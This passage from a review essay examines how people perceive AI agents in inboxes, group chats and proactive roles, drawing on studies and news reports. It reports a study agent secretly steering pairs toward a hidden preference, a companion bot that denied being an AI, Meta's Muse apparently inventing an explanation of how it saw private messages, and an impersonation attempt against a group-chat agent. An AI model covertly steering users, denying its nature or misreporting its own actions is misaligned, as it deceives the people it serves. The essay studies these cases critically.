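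These commitments are useful, but "reliably" and "comparable" need numerical definitions before anyone could apply them. What people say is also a poor measure by itself, as the Dutch user who called his chatbot "Nina" showed.

Borges and Gill give little weight to what people say when asked directly, because they reason that people can answer "tool" while behaving as if the agent were somebody. If users rated Liv somewhere between tool and entity, with no cluster at either end, they would not count that as a refutation. One of Borges's friends did roughly what they describe, insisting that Liv was "still a bot" while agreeing that it was "one of us". Lee and Hahn's participants also make this plausible, since some explained Allen's white lie by its feelings while denying that it had any. But discounting direct answers limits what the theory could establish. Even if every prediction came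 true, it would show that people behave socially towards agents in their contacts, but not whether they believe those agents have intentions.

### The nearest comparisons

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to meet the same agent either among their contacts or somewhere else. Researchers have run many studies inside messaging apps, but all the participants met the agent there. In *Chatbot advertising effectiveness*, Van den Broeck, Zarouali and Poels (2019) had 245 Facebook users order cinema tickets from a bot in Messenger. As with Lee and Hahn's Allen, nobody used the bot anywhere else, so the study can't isolate Messenger's effect.

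In *I Am Here to Assist You Today*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 242 Dutch adults to get a health insurance recommendation from either a chatbot called Sam, which had no picture, or a web form. Both asked the same questions, including whether the person had had several sexual partners in the past six months, and both recommended the same fictitious insurer.

The researchers expected people to see the chatbot as more human-like than the web page and so to be more persuaded by it. On a seven-point scale from machine-like to human-like, however, the chatbot averaged 3.8 and the web page 4.0. After adjustment for how familiar people were with each medium, the chatbot scored a negligible 0.05 points higher. People enjoyed the chatbot more, and those who enjoyed the interaction more were more willing to buy the insurance. This gave the chatbot a small indirect advantage,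 but its users were no more willing to buy overall.

Turning a form into a conversation seems a bigger change than moving a conversation from a tab to an inbox, and here it didn't make the software seem more human. That is a weak reason to expect little from placement, because a sample of 242 is too small to estimate a small effect precisely. The t statistic implies a standard error of about 0.18 points for the adjusted difference (the article prints 0.39, which doesn't fit). The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.2 standard deviations favouring the web page to 0.3 favouring the chatbot, which includes effects of the size one might expect from placement.

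The closest study of the public feed, *Is that a bot running the social media feed?* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2014), compared people's impressions of a Twitter account presented as a bot with their impressions of one presented as a human. It found no difference in how credible or competent at communicating the accounts seemed, or in people's intentions to interact with them. The human account scored higher on social attraction (roughly, wanting to spend time with someone) and task attraction (wanting to work with them). This fits the older experiments in which people put more effort into a relationship with a partner they believed to be human.

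The experiment tested the effect of what people thought was running the account. Both accounts were on Twitter, so the results don't show whether a place in the feed gives a bot the credibility of a person. The bot might have seemed just as credible on its own web page. The finding does suggest that researchers studying feeds should ask about credibility and liking separately, because a bot can be as credible as a human but less liked.

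People may also base their expectations of an agent on the software around it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students drew on what they already knew of language models and internet search. They trusted Copilot's answers more when it gave citations, without feeling any need to check them. If people treat an assistant in a browser partly as a search engine, they might treat one in an inbox partly as a friend. However, the interviewers took several of their questions from earlier research on search, such as why Copilot had chosen particular websites, which may have led the students to think about search. Nobody in the study used Copilot outside the browser.

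### Reach and other explanations

If people write to an agent far more often after a company moves it into their inbox, the reason may be that it is easier to reach. This is a simpler explanation than the one the company may draw, that people have begun to see the agent as somebody.

For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 30 women aged 18 to 22 at a government college in Lahore, Pakistan, before building a menstrual-health chatbot. Twenty-eight of the women knew My AI from Snapchat, but almost none had ever downloaded a separate AI app. Their college has no Wi-Fi, so they depend on mobile data, and phone companies sell discounted "social packages" that cover WhatsApp, Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat but not Google or general browsing. One woman had only a social package while revising for an economics exam. She asked My AI what monetary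 policy was and learned the answer in 15 minutes, though any tool inside Snapchat that could define the term would have served her equally well.

Even with My AI among their friends, the women often said they didn't consult it about menstruation because they were unsure who or what was behind it. "It is possible there is a male behind and not a female," one said. Most preferred Google or YouTube for health questions because they could compare several sources there. They used My AI heavily for homework despite these doubts and their reluctance to confide in it, but a log of their messages would have shown only the use.

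Shahnawaz and colleagues then put their own chatbot on WhatsApp, and 13 women sent it 403 messages in two weeks. They chose WhatsApp partly because of cost and partly because women who share a phone with their family already archive or delete chats there. A woman could tell an agent more on WhatsApp than elsewhere because she knows how to hide or delete the chat, whatever she thinks of the agent.

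Convenience may also explain some of the enthusiasm for Liv. One of Borges's interviewees said that other AI tools "all lose because they're not on WhatsApp". Borges and Gill take this as a sign that the channel makes using a tool more like talking to someone, but the interviewee could equally have been complaining about having to open another app.

Another explanation is the way the agent writes. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who talked to a chatbot called HeartBot afterwards identified it as a human. Each extra point they gave its messages for humanness, on a scale up to 7, was associated with 1.8 times the odds of identifying it as human, and no other predictor was significant in the adjusted model. The direction of the effect is uncertain, because people who already believed they were talking to a human may have rated the messages as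 more human. Still, the result is a reason to consider whether My AI's tone, rather than its position, explains how people responded to it, since both were introduced in the same release.

Placement could also lead people to mistake the agent for a human, as one woman did with the police chatbot Wout. Nearly all the other conversations in an inbox are with people, so a user who hasn't noticed the AI label could reasonably guess that a new one is too. The same applies to a new account in a feed. Researchers would need to analyse separately the users who make this mistake.

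### An experiment that could separate them

A research team could add persona to the clean test of placement by randomly assigning each participant to one of four versions of the same agent. The agent appears either as a thread in the participant's contact list or in a separate tab, and it has either a human persona, with a first name and a portrait, or a plain label such as "AI assistant". All four versions have the same model, memory, tools, reply speed and notifications. In the invented results below, participants rate how human-like the agent seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

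| | Separate tab | Contact list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 3.00 | 3.14 | 0.14 |
| Human persona | 3.40 | 3.82 | 0.42 |

The main effect of placement is the average of the two differences, 0.28 points or 0.2 standard deviations. The interaction is the gap between them, which is also 0.28 points here, and it measures how much more the contact list adds when the agent has a persona. A designer deciding whether to move an agent into the inbox mostly needs the main effect, whereas Borges and Gill's claim that the markers work together is about the interaction.

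Detecting the interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. With *n* people in each of the four cells, each cell's average has a standard error of 1/√*n* standard deviations. The main effect is the average of two differences between cells, and its standard error is also 1/√*n*. For an 80% chance of a significant result on a two-sided 5% test, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). For a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations, √*n* must be 2.8 ÷ 0.2 = 14, so each cell needs 196 people, or 784 in all. The interaction is one difference minus the other, with no halving, so its standard error is 2/√*n*. For an interaction of 0.2, √*n* must be 28, so each cell needs 784 people, or 3,136 in all.

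A strong version of Borges and Gill's theory could be tested with fewer people. If placing an agent in the contact list had no effect when it was plainly labelled and added 0.4 standard deviations when it had a persona, the interaction would be 0.4, and 784 people would be enough to detect it. The larger sample is needed for the weaker pattern in the table, where placement helps a little on its own and somewhat more with a persona.

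Now suppose the team recruits 80 people, 20 per cell. If the true main effect is 0.2, they have about a 14% chance of a significant result. For the interaction, the chance is about 7%, barely above the 5% they would get if there were no interaction. An estimated main effect would have to be at least 0.44 to be significant, so any effect they detected would appear at least twice its true size. They would also learn little from a null result, because the interval around an estimate of zero would run from −0.44 to 0.44. Several small teams studying the same modest effect could easily publish one large effect and a handful of null results. Pooling their data would help only if they had tested similar agents, asked similar questions and reported the null results too.

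Even 784 participants may be too few. If only half of the people with the agent in their contact list ever open the thread, the average effect in that group halves, and the team needs four times as many people to detect it. The team will also want to test what people do, believe, trust and disclose. Dividing the 5% significance level among these four outcomes to limit false positives raises the sample needed for the main effect to about 279 per cell.

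The team would also need to change the procedure to separate the effect of easier access from the effect on how people explain the agent's behaviour. It could ask every participant to complete the same set of conversations, so that nobody writes more just because the agent is easier to reach. If the contact list still changed how people explained the agent's behaviour, easier access would be an unlikely cause. The team could then let everyone use the agent as they liked for a month and count the messages. Easier access should lead the contact-list groups to send more messages, even if their answers about the agent's intentions were no different.

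Borges and Gill prefer to have each person try several versions, which requires far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's ratings of the two placements correlate at 0.5, about 196 people in total could be enough to detect a placement effect of 0.2. However, the first version may affect how people respond to the second. Someone who has had Liv among her contacts for a month may still think of it as Liv when it moves to a tab. Randomising the order lets the team check for this, but if it happens, they can use only the data from the first period. That leaves a comparison between groups, which needs a larger sample.

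Platforms are best placed to run such an experiment, and a sample of 3,136 people is very small for them. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), WhatsApp users at the end of 2024 could reach Meta AI through the search bar, through a button that opened a one-to-one chat, or inside their conversations, where it sometimes appeared much like another contact. Meta could randomly vary which of these routes each new user sees.

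Outside researchers can also put an agent on WhatsApp. Liv used its own phone number, and the Lahore team connected their chatbot through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. A university team could send half its participants to an agent on WhatsApp and half to a web page running the same agent. WhatsApp's familiar notifications and cheap data could also affect the results, so the team would need to match the notifications and pay for everyone's data.

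## An AI as a member of a group chat

In a group chat, friends can see when someone is rude to the agent or fond of it, unlike in an experiment where each participant is alone with it. The group also has habits about who speaks when and which messages can go unanswered, and an agent that joins has to fit in with them. People may already doubt who is speaking in a private thread, and that doubt grows when one member has added the agent for everyone.

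### One agent, three interfaces

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, tested whether an agent's position in a group changes how people treat it. They recruited 18 pairs of people who already knew each other, including friends, colleagues and partners. Each pair talked on a video call with Lisa, an AI agent with a cartoon face and a voice. The pairs played consultants to a fictional school and held three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, on the school's signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars.

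The researchers told one partner to argue from a strong preference and the other from a flexible one. Neither knew that Lisa also had a preference and was programmed to nudge them towards it. Each pair used a different interface for each discussion, and the researchers rotated the interfaces across the three topics.

| Interface | Where Lisa appeared | When Lisa could speak | What the pair controlled |
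|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At a virtual table, as prominent as the two people | When addressed, or after three seconds of silence; it could also raise a hand, with a ping | Nothing, except by talking |
| Peripheral | Smaller, outside the table | Only once invited in; until then it could raise a hand silently | A button that brought Lisa to the table or sent it back |
| Breakout | Not in the shared call | In a private room with one partner, without hearing the main discussion | When to visit Lisa, and when to leave |

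The researchers coded each turn of the recorded discussions and compared which kinds of turn tended to follow which. Overall, Roundtable and Breakout differed by 0.82 standard deviations. In turns that addressed or mentioned Lisa, Breakout differed from Roundtable by 1.8 standard deviations and from Peripheral by 1.7. These differences are very large, but some follow directly from the design. For example, after a private visit, every pair had to recap what Lisa had said, which nobody needs to do when both have heard it.

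### Good manners in front of a friend

The sense of obligation in the title is inferred from participants' behavior and interviews, since no questionnaire measured it. In Roundtable, pairs were comfortable leaving Lisa's hand up while they finished a thought, but they rarely ignored it altogether. One participant thought of Lisa as a "third coworker" and followed the usual norms. Another said they would have interrupted more if Lisa had been less kind. Pairs also turned to Lisa whenever the conversation slowed, or to check their thinking when they already agreed, which gave it more chances to push its preference.

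Unlike Nass's participants, who denied being polite to a computer, several participants in this study noticed their politeness and knew it was unnecessary. They said they disagreed with Lisa more politely than they would have in private because their partner was watching. "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans," one explained. Thanking an agent in a group chat is therefore even weaker evidence that someone believes it has feelings than thanking it in private.

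The politeness also had limits, and participants generally felt free to disagree with Lisa. Once two partners agreed with each other, they often dismissed Lisa's objections, and one said that they weren't going to treat it like a person and try to convince it. One partner's scepticism often led the other to question Lisa too.

Most pairs in Peripheral saw Lisa's raised hand, became curious and brought Lisa to the table earlier than they had planned. They then left it there for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly annoyed them. Removing Lisa could mean having to explain why, as when somebody asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" Most Peripheral discussions therefore ended up much like Roundtable ones, despite the button.

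In Breakout, people treated Lisa more as a tool, and some used it against each other. In one pair, both partners separately asked Lisa for help defeating the other's argument. People also brought back only the remarks that suited them, and they noticed Lisa's influence less. When one participant suggested cooking as a way to bring students together, Lisa praised the idea and then steered it towards where ingredients come from, which fit its hidden preference for teaching about global systems.

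The questionnaire results were more mixed. People rated Lisa as better at following the conversation in Roundtable and Peripheral than in Breakout, where it couldn't hear the conversation. Ratings of Lisa's usefulness and its influence on the final decision did not differ significantly between interfaces, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out moderate differences. Partners with strong preferences reported checking Lisa's claims most carefully in Peripheral. They also reported slacking off less in Roundtable, but that result is uncertain because the article gives a p-value of 0.046, while the test statistic printed beside it (5.76, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.056.

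### What the experiment can settle

This is the best evidence so far that interface design can cause people to treat an agent socially, because the same people behaved differently toward the same model, with the same name and face, depending on where it appeared.

It is less clear which part of the design was responsible. Lisa's visibility fell from Roundtable to Peripheral to Breakout while users' control over it rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Breakout also cut Lisa off from the conversation's context, which made it less capable as well as less visible. A version in which Lisa was absent from the table but could still hear everything would help distinguish these explanations.

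The results are weak evidence about friendships. The partners knew each other, but the researchers chose such pairs to keep familiarity constant and never compared them with strangers. They met for about two hours to discuss matters in which they had no stake, with an agent that neither had chosen and that would be gone afterwards. Half the participants had never used a voice AI. In a friends' WhatsApp group, one member may own the agent, and people who find it tiresome may have to put up with it for months or leave the group.

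### Liv among friends

Borges and Gill describe group chats with an AI member. Their single case can show what may happen when an agent joins a group of existing friends, but not how often it happens.

Information flowed in both directions between Borges's private life and his groups. When a friend proposed lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. Liv was being helpful, but Borges had not authorised it to share his schedule with the group. Friends soon asked Liv for gossip about him, which it refused to give. In the other direction, Liv could save what friends wrote in memory files on Borges's server, and that material could then surface in his private chat or in another group with different members. Borges and Gill call this "bidirectional information asymmetry", and in both directions the owner ends up knowing more than his friends.

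The group also couldn't tell who had decided what, because a message from Liv looked the same whether it carried out a request Borges had just made, followed a standing instruction he had set up weeks earlier, or was something he had never asked for. Liv organised lunches, for example, choosing venues and making reservations with Borges's credit card and email account. If friends disliked a restaurant, they couldn't know whether to blame his taste or the software. An owner could also use this doubt to blame the agent for an awkward message. One friend did give Liv credit, though, answering "Liv" when asked on an interviewer's form who deserved credit for a good analysis.

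It can also be unclear to the agent who is giving it instructions, because more than one person in a group can type them. One member tried several ways of impersonating Borges to authorise Liv to act. Liv checked the claim against the message's metadata and refused. An agent with the same spending powers but no such check might have obeyed, and the group would have seen the booking as an ordinary message from a trusted contact.

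Each group worked out its own norms. In one, Borges asked every member by name whether they were comfortable with Liv. In others he just introduced it, and responses ranged from shy silence to a blunt demand to know who Liv was. Some friends created a group solely to break the agent. When Borges began explaining Liv's architecture, one friend objected that he was "ruining the magic".

Friends rarely write such norms down. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of WhatsApp administrators who drafted group rules with Meta AI, reports that those running friend and family groups relied on trust and subtle social cues and saw AI-written rules as unnecessary or even disruptive. A friend who is tired of the agent therefore has no rule to point to and has to talk to its owner.

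Some friends also formed attachments to Liv that Borges had not planned, which Borges and Gill call "parasocial contagion". The word "parasocial" originally described the one-sided bonds that audiences form with television performers. One mother who had posted a photo of her baby wrote, "Liv, why didn't you react to the photo of my son?", adding that he was very cute and already had two little teeth. Borges and Gill conclude that she was hurt. Her words alone could also be teasing, but she later read the passages describing her reaction and approved them without asking for changes. Either way, she held Liv to the expectation that group members respond to baby photos.

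Another friend wrote to Liv after a service outage, "just checking you're okay", and said she would never do this for an app. Three of the twelve people who answered Borges's questions went on to build their own agents, and one became attached enough to say it would be hard to give hers up. These later attachments are weaker evidence about group chats, because people had built the agents for themselves. Friends of an enthusiastic engineer might well have done that without ever sharing a chat with Liv.

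### Agreeing to the agent and agreeing to its memory

The mother had agreed to Liv being in the group but, according to Borges and Gill, not to what the software could then do with her son's photo. They distinguish consent to an agent's *presence* (it may be in the chat and speak there) from consent to its *processing* (it may analyse and store what members post). People who have used ChatGPT on their own tend to think of an AI's memory as about them and under their control. But Liv's memory belonged to Borges, and his friends could not inspect it or know what it held about them.

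Banning AI agents from a group chat would not stop members from remembering things, taking screenshots, forwarding messages or pasting the conversation into a chatbot without telling the others. But an agent can collect everything by default, search it months later and repeat it in another conversation, without any member deciding that a particular remark was worth keeping. Members who know a friend is discreet can't infer that the friend's agent will be.

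Borges and Gill ran into the same distinction in their own research. Their first consent form covered survey answers but did not clearly cover analysis of the group's messages. They later asked all thirteen people whose messages they had used for separate consent to use messages sent before Liv arrived, messages sent after, and specific quotations. Everyone agreed. That suggests the distinction needn't put people off once somebody explains it, although all thirteen were friends who had stayed in the groups.

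Other designs separate the two kinds of consent. Borges and Gill note that when OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group chats, ChatGPT neither used its saved memories of people there nor created new ones. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Google tried in more than 20 of its own teams. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined, the agent could not draw on private chats when it wrote to the group, and members could add "#NoAgent" to a message to stop the agent from reading it. The messaging app Keybase puts an icon beside each message that a bot can read, according to *Bots can Snoop* (2024).

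### An agent that talks too much

A group that agrees to include an agent still has to decide how much it should say. In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) added an agent called Koala to Slack, the workplace messaging app, where it appeared as a participant with an "APP" tag beside its name. Eighteen IBM employees in groups of three brainstormed for three minutes at a time, first without Koala, then with a version that replied only when addressed, and finally with one that also contributed whenever it rated its own reply as valuable enough.

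Everyone preferred having the AI agent Koala to not having it, but 13 of the 18 preferred the version that waited. People in all six groups found the other version distracting. One person compared it to a "pedantic student" who left no room for others, and another felt that the humans had lost a race against the machines. In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024) counted 171 ideas in the sessions with Koala, 124 of them proposed by the agent. The groups did not discuss 84 of Koala's ideas any further, but a third of the ideas they finally selected had started with Koala.

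Every group used the talkative version last, so tiredness or comparison with the quieter version may have affected their preferences. Nine months later, 14 of the same people tried a revised Koala. It had a newer model, instructions not to dominate, and a settings panel that let anyone in the group make it speak less or only on request. People found it calmer, and no group switched off its unprompted contributions. They rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but the improvement may have come from the new model or instructions instead.

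People valued these controls more than they used them. Only one person changed the settings independently, and later worried that this had been "very intrusive" towards a colleague, who hadn't minded. Similarly, some pairs had left Lisa at the table even though they found her irritating. Muting an agent in a private thread affects nobody else, but in a group it overrides other people's choices. Participants suggested letting an administrator control the settings or putting each change to a vote. One pointed out that in large groups many people would never see a proposed change.

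### Months instead of minutes

The Google trial lasted five months, and the agent sent more than 11,000 responses. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. The interviewees had no existing idea of what kind of colleague the agent was, and each worked out separately what it was and how to relate to it. They also felt that the agent should gradually earn its freedom to act. The researchers worked for the same company as the team that built the agent, although they chose the participants and analysed the interviews independently.

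The largest deployment is in China. *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that users of the social media app Xiaohongshu can create, add to group chats and summon by typing "@" and the agent's name. In a comparison of groups with and without them, the agents increased message volume by 28.8%, but group activity by only 4%. The article doesn't say whether the 28.8% includes the agents' own messages, so the increase in messages between people may have been much smaller. Of more than a million agents, 97% were for entertainment or companionship.

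About 65% of weekly active users were minors, which makes consent to data processing even harder to obtain. A member who brings an agent into a group of teenagers may expose other children's messages to it, and those children's parents may not know the group exists.

None of these larger studies measured whether people came to see the agent as having intentions, and first impressions may not last. *Out of sync* (2026) follows 17 teams of undergraduates through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate named Alex Ivy, which decided for itself when to join in. Teams with a supportive version of Alex at first rated their collaboration lower than teams with a version focused on thinking through the problem, but by the end they rated it higher. Lisa's pairs had about 15 minutes with each interface, and Koala's groups had three minutes with each version, so those results may reflect only first impressions.

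## Agents that write first or act on their own

When an agent answers a question, the user knows why it wrote, but the reason for an unprompted message is less obvious. People who hear from a friend out of the blue wonder what the friend wants. An agent's messages appear in the same inbox and in the same form, so users may also wonder what the agent wants, which assumes that it wants something.

People infer motives from much less than a message. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving about. Only one described it purely in terms of shapes. The others mostly told a story about living beings, usually people. Nothing visibly pushed the shapes, which may be why the students explained the movement by motives.

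Meta's Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and is designed to send suggestions unprompted, according to Gear Live's *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026). Axios reported that Muse doesn't ask again before doing lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised, because Meta's executives worried that people who had to approve every small action would start doing so by reflex. A user who authorised a task three weeks ago and has forgotten may well think it was the agent's idea.

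### A month with Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave people a chatbot with hidden goals and then showed them the goals. In the summer of 2025, 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, chatted with an AI companion called Day on a website the researchers had built. They had to complete only eight five-minute sessions but spent an average of 3.4 hours chatting, about five times the minimum. Together they produced roughly 75 hours of conversation in about 192 sessions. The time between a participant's first and last chat averaged about a month and ranged from 7 to 52 days.

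Two language models ran Day. At the start of each session, one of them reread everything the participant had written to Day and produced a psychological profile, notes on how to talk to this person, a selection of memories and a few goals for the conversation, such as understanding the roots of a participant's guilt. The second model wrote Day's messages, following these notes and one of two standing strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day stayed on a subject, asked probing questions and kept going when people tried to deflect. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it followed the participant's cues, switched topics at random and had instructions to "get bored".

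Day used the vertical strategy with everyone until 22 July, the horizontal one until 22 August and then the vertical one again, so 18 of the 22 people experienced both without being told. In a 40-minute interview at the end, they first picked out interesting moments from their own chats, then read extracts from other people's. Only then did the researchers reveal Day's strategies and the profile, notes, memories and goals it had used for each person.

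Day sent the first message of each session, but participants decided when sessions began and ended, so the study tested an agent that takes the initiative only within chats people have chosen to open. A notification from Muse that interrupts people during their day would probably make them wonder more about its motives. Day was also on its own website, so the study didn't test the effect of placing an agent in an inbox.

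### Digging deeper and changing the subject

Eleven of the 22 participants said Day sometimes seemed to have "its own agenda", mainly because of how it asked questions. One woman felt pushed by its rapid questions and said she needed time to relax. Day kept returning to law school even though she had tried to change the subject. When a man tried to close a topic, Day objected, saying it was "invested now". This startled him because he was used to software that let him stop. Four participants liked Day's initiative, and one of them thought Day asked better follow-up questions than people do.

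Day's persistence made it seem purposeful at first, but less so with enough repetition. Eight people said it felt fake when Day returned to old topics, and they began to see it as a script instead of a partner.

Changes of topic felt more like Day taking over. One man complained that horizontal Day moved on every five answers. A woman also noticed the changes but was grateful for them. She said that ChatGPT tended to agree with her when she vented, and she would spiral, whereas Day interrupted her train of thought by saying it was more curious about something else. She described this as Day having a mind of its own.

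Horizontal Day's instructions told it to have motives such as boredom or curiosity, and it stated one when it changed the subject. People may have been responding to the stated motive more than to the change. A version that changed the subject without giving a motive would have helped to separate the two.

Day was also instructed to present itself as human. Participants had agreed to talk to an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but when one of them asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. Five people objected to its claims that it had made coffee or eaten lunch, and one said an AI that pretended to be a real person would lose his trust. Pretending to be human may have made Day seem more like it had intentions to some people and more like a badly written program to others.

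### What the reveal changed

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently after learning about Day's goals, but they disagreed about what the goals meant. One man was pleased that the goals had kept Day from being a "wet blanket", though he feared that knowing the mechanics would make him look for hooks in every message. The woman who had felt pushed concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". She had told it about being bullied, so she had more reason than most to mind that it had a plan. But she also thought that seeing the plan in advance would have helped her organise her side of the conversation.

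A third reaction was indifference. One woman said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. She had always treated Day as something that should work for her, so the reveal changed little for her.

The reveal was more deflating for people who thought Day had been learning about them. One participant believed that Day had noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but horizontal Day never went deep with anyone. Three people laughed at themselves for changing their behaviour to try to influence it. Even so, 16 of the 22 credited Day with responding to them, and participants kept saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

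Yun and colleagues organise all this by four dimensions of agency and ask whether each lay with the human, the AI or both together. The table applies the four dimensions to Day.

| Dimension | Meaning | What people noticed in Day | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Forming goals | It seemed to have an agenda | Goals that another model wrote before each session |
| Execution | Acting with real effects | A couple visited a bookshop because Day suggested it | A line of text, which the couple chose to follow |
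| Adaptation | Adjusting to the other side | It seemed to learn what people disliked | Sometimes a fixed strategy, sometimes real use of earlier chats |
| Delimitation | Setting limits | It declined a detailed role play | Possibly the model maker's safety measures; the researchers weren't sure |

"Both together" covers cases such as a topic that a participant and Day each kept returning to. The scheme also distinguishes writing first from carrying out a request. When a user asks Muse to book a hotel, the goal is the user's, but when Muse proposes the trip, the user may wonder where the goal came from.

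The counts are less reliable than the descriptions. Of the 22 participants, 11 reported an agenda, and even if the sample had been random, that would be compatible with anything from about 28% to 72% of the population. The participants were acquaintances of acquaintances, several worked in technology, and they knew that researchers would read their chats. The study had no ordinary chatbot for comparison. The two researchers who analysed the interviews also looked for words like "want" and "decide" as signs of agency, so someone who said Day "wanted depth" as shorthand would look much like someone who believed it.

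### A Story nobody posted

Day's researchers could tell people exactly what had caused its behaviour, but users of commercial agents usually have to guess. On the evening of 15 August 2023, Snapchat's My AI posted a Story, a short-lived post that users share with their friends. It lasted about a second and seemed to show part of a wall and a ceiling. My AI then stopped answering messages. Some users were alarmed, and a few wondered whether the picture showed their own home.

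Snap said that My AI had suffered a temporary outage and that the bot had no Stories feature. An outage explains the silence well but not the picture, which Snap never publicly accounted for.

My AI's placement among users' friends probably made the incident more disturbing. If a chatbot on a web page had shown a stray image for a second, most people would have taken it for a loading error. On Snapchat, though, friends choose to share Stories, and they may not reply afterwards because they are annoyed or busy. Users could explain the post in at least three ways: My AI had done it for reasons of its own, Snap had been testing something or collecting pictures, or the software had broken. News outlets settled on a software fault, which fits the evidence best.

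### How did Muse know?

A September 2026 case involving Muse is harder to interpret. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when he got a push notification from Muse suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reported that Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages.

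*Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) includes an account from The Verge in which Aten asked Muse how it had got its information. Muse answered that it had seen only notification previews and had not been reading his texts. When Aten asked how it was getting the previews, it had no good answer.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Andy Stone, its communications vice president, said that users of the Mac app have to turn on both Full Disk Access, a macOS permission, and Muse's own connector for Messages. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's AI lab, added that even a bug in Muse could not get past Apple's protection. But Aten reported that Full Disk Access had been off at the time, according to 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

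Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested the denial on his own computer. He added code to his Mac app that tried to open the Messages database, and the operating system blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program, which triggered a permission request that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse didn't read the database without permission, and he thinks it made up its explanation about notifications. He also says it's very hard to reconstruct afterwards what went wrong.

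His test doesn't cover every route. Muse also asks Mac users for permission to record the screen, which would presumably let it see an open conversation. Nobody has shown that this happened to Aten.

Muse's explanation may well have been false without being a lie, because a language model asked how it learned something will normally give a plausible answer whether or not it has a record of how it did. TechRadar wrote that Muse had "lied", which implies that Muse knew the true answer and hid it. Aten's best evidence about what happened was the permission settings on his Mac rather than anything Muse told him.

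### Agent, company or fault

What users do next depends on what they blame. Someone who blames the agent may stop confiding in it, or argue with it as Aten did. Someone who blames Meta will check the permissions, delete the app or complain to a regulator, while someone who assumes a fault will report it and wait for an update. Users who misjudge the cause can waste effort or stay exposed. For example, a user who decides that Muse is just nosy might tell it to stop but leave on the permission that let it see the message.

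Meta could also benefit if users blame the agent. Yun and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often blamed AIs less than humans for comparable wrongdoing. If users direct their annoyance at a character called Muse and then forgive it, less of that annoyance reaches Meta. But Meta's reputation seems to limit this benefit. Days before the dispute, a New Mexico jury had found that the company misled users about their data, and Reece thought no technical evidence would reassure people who already distrust it.

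The three explanations can also all be partly right. In November, Reuters reported on internal posts in which Meta employees complained about unprompted messages from Muse. One employee was chatting about weather and tides for fishing when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A member of Meta's AI team replied that Muse seemed to be hallucinating, or making things up. He blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). He said the inventions tended towards uncomfortable topics such as money and security.

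On this account, the balance was an error, but Meta had deliberately set Muse up to message users unprompted, and the model filled the message with something alarming. Users who wondered about Muse's intentions would have done better to consider Meta's aim, which was to get them to come back.

The Signal reminder probably has a different cause, since it concerned a message in an app that Muse could plausibly see. Meta pointed out that Android users can give apps access to their notifications, and said that they must opt in. One employee had posted that his Muse came with this access already on. Both accounts may be true, because Meta's staff use different versions from the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *An extreme privacy violation* that Meta called the incidents isolated.

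### Experiments with agents that start conversations

Researchers have begun to compare agents that write first with agents that wait. *ComPeer* (2024) describes a chatbot for emotional support that picks out significant events in a person's conversations and later writes to ask about them. In a one-week experiment with 24 people, those who used this version engaged more than those who had to start every conversation themselves. Part of that difference is almost automatic, because every message the chatbot sends gives people something to reply to. The higher engagement doesn't show that people thought the chatbot cared or had goals.

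*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes an agent that takes part in group conversations. While others talk, it generates possible remarks, scores how worthwhile each one is, and speaks when a score is high enough. Compared with an agent that only predicted whose turn it was to speak, people rated it more human-like and its timing more appropriate. It seemed more human because it spoke at sensible moments, so badly timed messages may make an agent seem less human. This fits the experiment with Koala, an agent that IBM employees found distracting when it spoke without being asked.

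Neither experiment asked people why they thought the agent had written. A test could send everyone the same unprompted message, add a reason for half of them, such as "You asked for price alerts on 3 September", and then ask everyone to explain in their own words why they got it. If people who saw the reason mentioned the agent's wishes less often, the missing explanation was much of the reason people attributed wishes to the agent.

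### What surveys ask

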